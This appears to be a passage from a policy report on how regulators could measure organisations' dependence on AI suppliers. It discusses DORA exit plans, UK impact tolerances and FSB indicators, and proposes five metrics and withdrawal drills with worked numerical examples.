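Banks and insurers must plan for the loss of a supplier in much more detail. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to them since January 2025 and covers information and communications technology (ICT) services, which include cloud computing. It requires each firm to keep a register of all its ICT contracts, marking those that support critical or important functions. The firm must report new contracts to its supervisor at least once a year and hand over the full register on request.

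For critical or important functions, the firm also needs an *exit plan*, a written and tested plan for leaving the supplier. DORA sets a high standard, requiring the firm to be able to leave without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of service to clients. But Article 28 requires plans to be "sufficiently tested" without specifying how many days an exit may take or what counts as a test. One bank might test its plan by moving a day's live payments to another supplier, while a second bank might only discuss its plan in a meeting, and a supervisor could not compare the two.

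DORA exit plans mostly cover replacing a service, rather than doing without it. A firm must be able to transfer the service to another supplier or bring it in-house. A bank could meet this requirement by running an open model on its own servers, even if none of its staff could do the work without AI. Contracts for critical functions must also include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service. This helps a bank that chooses to leave, but a supplier that has just received a recall order could not keep the service running.

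Supervisors have already used the registers to choose the first suppliers for direct EU oversight, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The law firm TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* counts 19 of these suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. One criterion for choosing them is how hard a supplier is to replace, including the money, time and risk of moving data and work elsewhere.

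Supervisors paid more attention to dependence on suppliers during 2026. The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of ICT failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of financial trades, came under pressure to use more cloud suppliers (Alexander, 2026, *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*). Oversight may have limited force against American companies, though. DORA's third-party list includes some EU subsidiaries, but control over cloud providers could still be weak (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*). On 2 December, officials in Paris indicated that specialist AI developers could also come under direct supervision (Business Quarter, 2026, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*).

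British financial rules start from the service rather than the supplier. Since 2022, banks, insurers and some other financial firms have had to identify their important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, meaning the most disruption the service could suffer without causing intolerable harm. Firms must express each tolerance at least partly as a length of time. They had until March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The Treasury can also designate suppliers as *critical third parties*, which financial regulators then oversee directly. These suppliers must plan how to end their services in an orderly way and rehearse their response to incidents with some of the firms they supply.

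An impact tolerance would be useful for AI because it doesn't depend on the cause of the disruption. If a bank can tolerate two days without payment screening, it needs a way to restore the service within two days, whether its model has crashed or a regulator has recalled it. But the bank could meet its tolerance by switching to another model, unless the test scenario rules that out.

### What regulators count now

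The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) has the most complete list of AI indicators. The Board coordinates financial regulators internationally, and its list is advisory. The table gives a selection from it.

| What regulators want to know | Indicators | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Use of outside suppliers | Share of AI applications that third parties provide; share that use pre-trained models | Surveys, supplier registers |
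| Criticality | Number of critical services that rely on third-party AI | Registers, banks' recovery plans |
| Concentration | Critical AI services that depend on one supplier or on closely connected ones | Registers, firms' checks on their suppliers |
| Substitutability | Cost and performance of rival services; cost and time to switch | Public rankings of models, estimates |
| Systemic importance | Number of major institutions whose critical operations use third-party AI | Supervisory records |

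Regulators are a long way from collecting all this. In early 2025 the Board received 28 survey responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected AI monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Firms also disagree about definitions. If a bank modifies a model it bought, some would report it as a third-party model and others as their own. Regulators that ask which uses are critical tend to rely on the firms' own judgment, and the Board found little evidence that anyone was examining substitutability in depth.

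The Financial Stability Board considers the surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority among the richest public sources. According to these surveys, third parties implemented 33% of AI uses in British finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most-named model suppliers accounted for 44% of firms' mentions of model suppliers, up from 18%. Each mention counts equally, whether a bank sends the supplier ten requests a day or a million. Firms rated only about 16% of third-party uses as highly material, but that was in 2024, before AI agents took over whole tasks.

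None of the Board's indicators measures how much work a bank could do without AI. The closest is the degree of human involvement in automated decisions, but a person who approves a model's decisions all day may not be able to make them without it.

### Five candidate measures

Regulators could fill much of this gap with five measures, some of which build on the registers that banks already keep.

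| Measure | Definition | Who would report it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested time to exit | Days from an order to stop until the service meets an agreed standard without the system | The organisation that uses the system |
| Output without the system | Cases completed per day without it, as a share of cases completed with it | The organisation that uses the system |
| Recent exit tests | Share of critical functions that had an exit test in the past 12 months | Each organisation, to its sector's regulator |
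| Supplier concentration | Share of a sector's critical AI work that depends on each supplier | Suppliers and customers, separately |
| Shared dependence | Share of fallbacks that rely on the same model, cloud or chip supplier as the main system | Each organisation, with information from its suppliers |

#### Tested time to exit

Each organisation would report how long it would take to switch to another model and how long to switch to working without AI. The regulator has to set the required standard of service in advance, because any hospital can stop using a model quickly if it lets the work stop too. Impact tolerances could serve as that standard in British finance, and other sectors would need something similar.

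An auditor could use the supplier's logs to find when the last request reached the old model, and check that the service met the standard on that date. The easiest way to cheat would be to declare the exit finished before the hardest cases had been moved. An organisation might also call in retired clerks for the day of the test. A regulator could make this harder by giving little notice of the date.

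Some exits take longer than any test. If a hospital has not reached the standard by the end of a week-long test, it should report "more than seven days" and its output on the last day. A more precise figure, such as a forecast of 43 days, would mostly be a guess.

#### Output without the system

Suppose a hospital produces 500 patient summaries a day with AI. In a test without it, staff produce 300, or 60% of normal output, but work 50% more hours than usual. At that rate, they would produce about 200 in normal hours, or 40%. Organisations would therefore have to report hours as well as cases, and count any staff they borrowed.

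Quality is harder to check. Reviewers could grade a mix of summaries from ordinary days and test days without knowing which were which. Besides lowering quality, an organisation could cheat by giving its staff easy cases or by working slowly before the test to lower the baseline. Drawing cases at random would prevent the first, and basing the baseline on several months of earlier records would make the second harder.

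The share also changes over time, so it means little without the day of measurement. Suppose a benefits service handles 10,000 cases a day with its present model. If it moves to a rival model, capacity falls to 8,000 and recovers evenly to 10,000 over 30 days. If it returns to human work, capacity falls to 4,000 and recovers evenly to 9,000 over 180 days, as the service hires and trains staff.

| | Move to a rival model | Return to staff |
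|---|---|---|
| Output on the first day | 80% | 40% |
| Output after recovery | 100% | 90% |
| Average daily shortfall during recovery | 1,000 cases | 3,500 cases |
| Cases lost during recovery | 30,000 | 630,000 |
| Cases lost after recovery | None | 1,000 a day |
| Cases lost in the first year | 30,000 | 815,000 |

A regulator that knew only the switching figure would miss more than 96% of the first-year loss from giving up AI. Time to exit alone would also be misleading, because returning the work to staff takes six times as long as switching, but the service loses 21 times as many cases during the transition.

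Giving up AI could cause a larger expected loss than switching models, even though switching is probably needed more often. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the service has to replace its model and a 1% chance that it has to give up AI. The expected first-year loss is then 3,000 cases from switching and 8,150 from giving up AI. The two expected losses would be equal if giving up AI were about 27 times less likely than switching.

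Cases counted as "lost" may only be delayed. After switching, the service would have a backlog of 30,000 cases, which it could clear in 60 days if it handled 500 extra cases a day. After returning the work to staff, it could never catch up, because 10,000 cases would arrive each day and staff could handle only 9,000. The effect on claimants depends on which cases wait. If 3,000 of each day's cases are urgent and staff can identify them, even the first day's capacity of 4,000 is enough to handle all the urgent ones.

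The example also assumes that this service is the only one abandoning its AI system. If every benefits office and insurer were hiring at once, as in the example of the 100 insurers, recovery might take 360 days instead of 180, which would double the loss during recovery to 1.26 million cases.

#### Recent exit tests

An organisation with 20 critical functions that tested eight of them in the past year would report 40%. This is the easiest of the five measures to collect, and probably the easiest to manipulate. If the organisation reclassified ten of the untested functions as non-critical, its score would rise to 80% without any new tests. A regulator could check the organisation's list against those of similar organisations and against the supplier's records, which would show whether a supposedly minor function sends the model thousands of requests a day.

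Regulators also need to define "test". Reading through the plan, restoring data to a rival's system and working for a day without AI are different exercises, and a regulator should count them separately. It should include failed tests in the count, because a hospital that discovers it can't cope has learned something useful, and if failure lowers its score, it will choose tests it is sure to pass.

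#### Supplier concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. If three suppliers handle 40%, 30% and 30% of a sector's critical AI work, the index is 3,400. If the first two resell the same company's model, the true shares are 70% and 30%, and the index is 5,800.

Customers may not know whose model they are using, so the regulator would have to compare customers' registers with suppliers' sales records. It should also measure each supplier's share by critical work instead of by contracts, because organisations could otherwise improve their score by signing a second contract that they hardly use. If a hospital sends 95% of its requests to one model and 5% to another under separate contracts, counting contracts gives a concentration index of 5,000, while counting requests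 gives 9,050.

Concentration mostly indicates how much work would have to move if one supplier failed, not how much of it people could do without AI.

#### Shared dependence

Suppose 100 hospitals each name one fallback. Sixty name another AI model, and 40 name clerks or older software. The regulator traces the 60 models and finds that ten are the hospital's current model under another brand, 35 (including those ten) run in the same cloud as the current model, and 55 use chips from the same company. Shared dependence across the 100 hospitals is then 10% for models, 35% for clouds and 55% for chips.

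Regulators should keep these three figures separate because the failures take effect at different speeds. A fault in a model affects its copies at once, and a cloud outage can stop every model in the same data centres within minutes. A chip company's collapse would leave the chips already in use running, but over the following months it could prevent suppliers from expanding to serve new customers.

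If a regulator recalled every model with the same fault, all 60 AI fallbacks could disappear together. If clerks at 15 of the other 40 hospitals search records with software that has AI built in, only 25 hospitals have a fallback that works without AI. Organisations could easily overlook or omit this built-in AI, and suppliers may treat their own suppliers' names as confidential. DORA requires contracts to state whether a supplier may subcontract critical services, but the Financial Stability Board still describes AI supply chains as one of the hardest areas to assess. The surest check is to cut off the shared component during a test and see which fallbacks stop.

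### Running a withdrawal drill

Most of these measures require people to try working without the system. A regulator could arrange this for a sample of services. For example, if 300 hospitals in a country use AI to summarise records, the regulator could pick 30 at random. Volunteers would be a poor substitute for a random sample, as METR's experiment with programmers showed. The regulator could excuse a hospital that is dealing with an emergency, but it should record every exemption and the reason for it.

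The drill could become more demanding in stages:

1. Clerks and doctors summarise last month's records without AI while the live system runs as usual. This puts no patient at risk, but nobody is waiting for the results, so staff may work more carefully than they normally could.
2. The hospital handles a random tenth of its new cases without AI for a week. Staff then face real deadlines, and the hospital can hand the work back to the model if a queue builds up.
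3. Hospitals that coped with the earlier stages switch the model off for a full week, with a rule agreed in advance for when to stop.

Staff would record how many summaries they finished, how long each took and which tasks they skipped. Reviewers would check a sample of the summaries for errors. Measuring output on the first, third and fifth days would show whether people were adapting or postponing work. The regulator could also run the final stage at every hospital in one region at once to find out whether several had planned to borrow the same clerks, which separate drills would miss.

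The direct cost need not be large. If each of the 30 hospitals hired 20 temporary clerks for five days at £200 each per day, the total would be £600,000. The risk to patients could matter more. If each hospital produces 500 summaries a day, a five-day drill covering every case would involve 75,000 summaries. If serious errors rose from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the drill would cause 75 extra errors. Limiting it to a tenth of cases would cut that to seven or eight. Running the model afterwards as a second check would catch some of these errors, but not the drug allergies that the model tends to miss.

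Financial regulators already accept some risk from live testing. Under DORA, some large firms must let testers attack their live systems as a real intruder would. The testers must be suitably qualified and have indemnity insurance. A firm that uses its own staff needs its regulator's approval and must avoid conflicts of interest. A health regulator could adopt these safeguards. It would also need to keep individual results confidential at first, because a list of hospitals that can't work without their AI system would help an attacker.

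A sample of 30 hospitals gives only a rough national estimate. If 12 met the standard, the true national share would probably be between 23% and 57%. That range is narrow enough to show that a three-week recall deadline would be unrealistic for many hospitals, but too wide to detect a small improvement the next year.

A one-week drill also can't show how long hiring and retraining would take. To estimate that, the regulator could ask the hospital how many current staff have done the work without the AI system in the past two years, how many more it would need, and how long it took to train the last few people it hired. The regulator should label the answers as estimates.

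### The case against tracking

The most immediate objection is the burden of reporting. Regulators told the Financial Stability Board that collecting AI data takes a lot of resources on both sides and often requires follow-up conversations. If 5,000 organisations each spent 40 hours a year on reports, at £50 an hour, the annual cost would be £10 million, excluding drills. Some regulators suggested asking only a few high-value questions, and one that got a very high response to a voluntary survey attributed this to the survey's simplicity. Limiting the reports to the 500 organisations where an interruption would do serious harm within days would cut the cost to £1 million. Regulators could reasonably exempt most users of AI, such as a firm that drafts its newsletters with a chatbot.

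Critics could also say that the figures would look more exact than they are. An exit time of 43 days depends on the standard of service, the season and how many experienced people were at work. Ministers might compare hospitals on differences that are mostly due to chance. Publishing ranges and comparing each hospital with its own earlier results would help. Some findings don't need much precision, such as a hospital having to stop a drill after two hours because nobody can find the old forms.

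Critics will sometimes be right that fallback staff cost too much. Suppose the benefits service could keep a team of trained clerks for £500,000 a year. If it had to give up AI, it could handle 7,000 cases on the first day instead of 4,000, and would still take 180 days to recover to 9,000 a day. The loss during recovery would fall from 630,000 cases to 360,000. With a 1% chance each year of having to give up AI, the team would save an average of 2,700 cases a year, at about £185 each. That might be worth paying to prevent people from losing their rent money, but not to keep routine letters on time.

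However, the clerks could process a random sample of cases without AI every week, which would keep them in practice and provide a check on the model's accuracy. The service would then benefit from the £500,000 it spends even if it never had to give up AI. It would also learn from this routine work how many cases it can process without AI, so it might need fewer drills.

A more serious worry is that tracking would discourage useful AI. A clinic that never had interpreters might start using AI translation. Because it could translate nothing without the system, it would get the worst possible score for offering patients something new. A clinic that replaced its interpreters with the same software would also score poorly, but a recall would leave its patients worse off than they were before the clinic adopted AI. Regulators should therefore record what each service could do before it had AI,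 and be slow to demand a fallback for work that nobody used to do. The case for leniency weakens with time, even for the first clinic, because patients may move nearby or other clinics may close their own services if they expect the AI translation to continue.

Suppliers might also use the results to resist regulation. A company facing a recall could argue that it was unthinkable because the benefits service would lose 815,000 cases in a year. But the service would lose those cases whether or not anyone had measured them. A regulator that knows the figure in advance can set a longer deadline, recall the model from the least dependent services first or pay for temporary staff. It would still need an estimate of the harm from leaving the model in use, which none of the five measures provides.

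### From one hospital to a whole country

The measures "time to exit" and "output without the system" are most useful for a single organisation, whose managers can respond by training staff or repairing an old procedure. National averages of these measures can be badly misleading. Suppose nine services can each stop using AI in ten days, but all of them need data from a tenth service that takes 100 days. The average is 19 days, yet none of the ten can work normally until day 100.

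Supplier concentration and the share of functions tested recently are more useful to a sector regulator, because it can see which suppliers its organisations share and can require tests. The regulator would also run the joint drill, since a hospital cannot find out on its own whether neighbouring hospitals are relying on the same temporary clerks.

Shared dependence matters most at the national level, because hospitals, banks and ministries may have different regulators and still use the same model in the same data centres. A financial supervisor with a complete register of banks' suppliers would not know that hospitals' fallback was the same cloud that banks use. A national body would have to combine the registers, and it could also add up the people each sector expects to hire in an emergency. Hospitals might plan to recruit 5,000 clerks, insurers 4,000 and benefits offices 6,000, when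 only 7,000 suitable people are looking for work. Each plan may look sound to its sector's regulator, but they can't all succeed.
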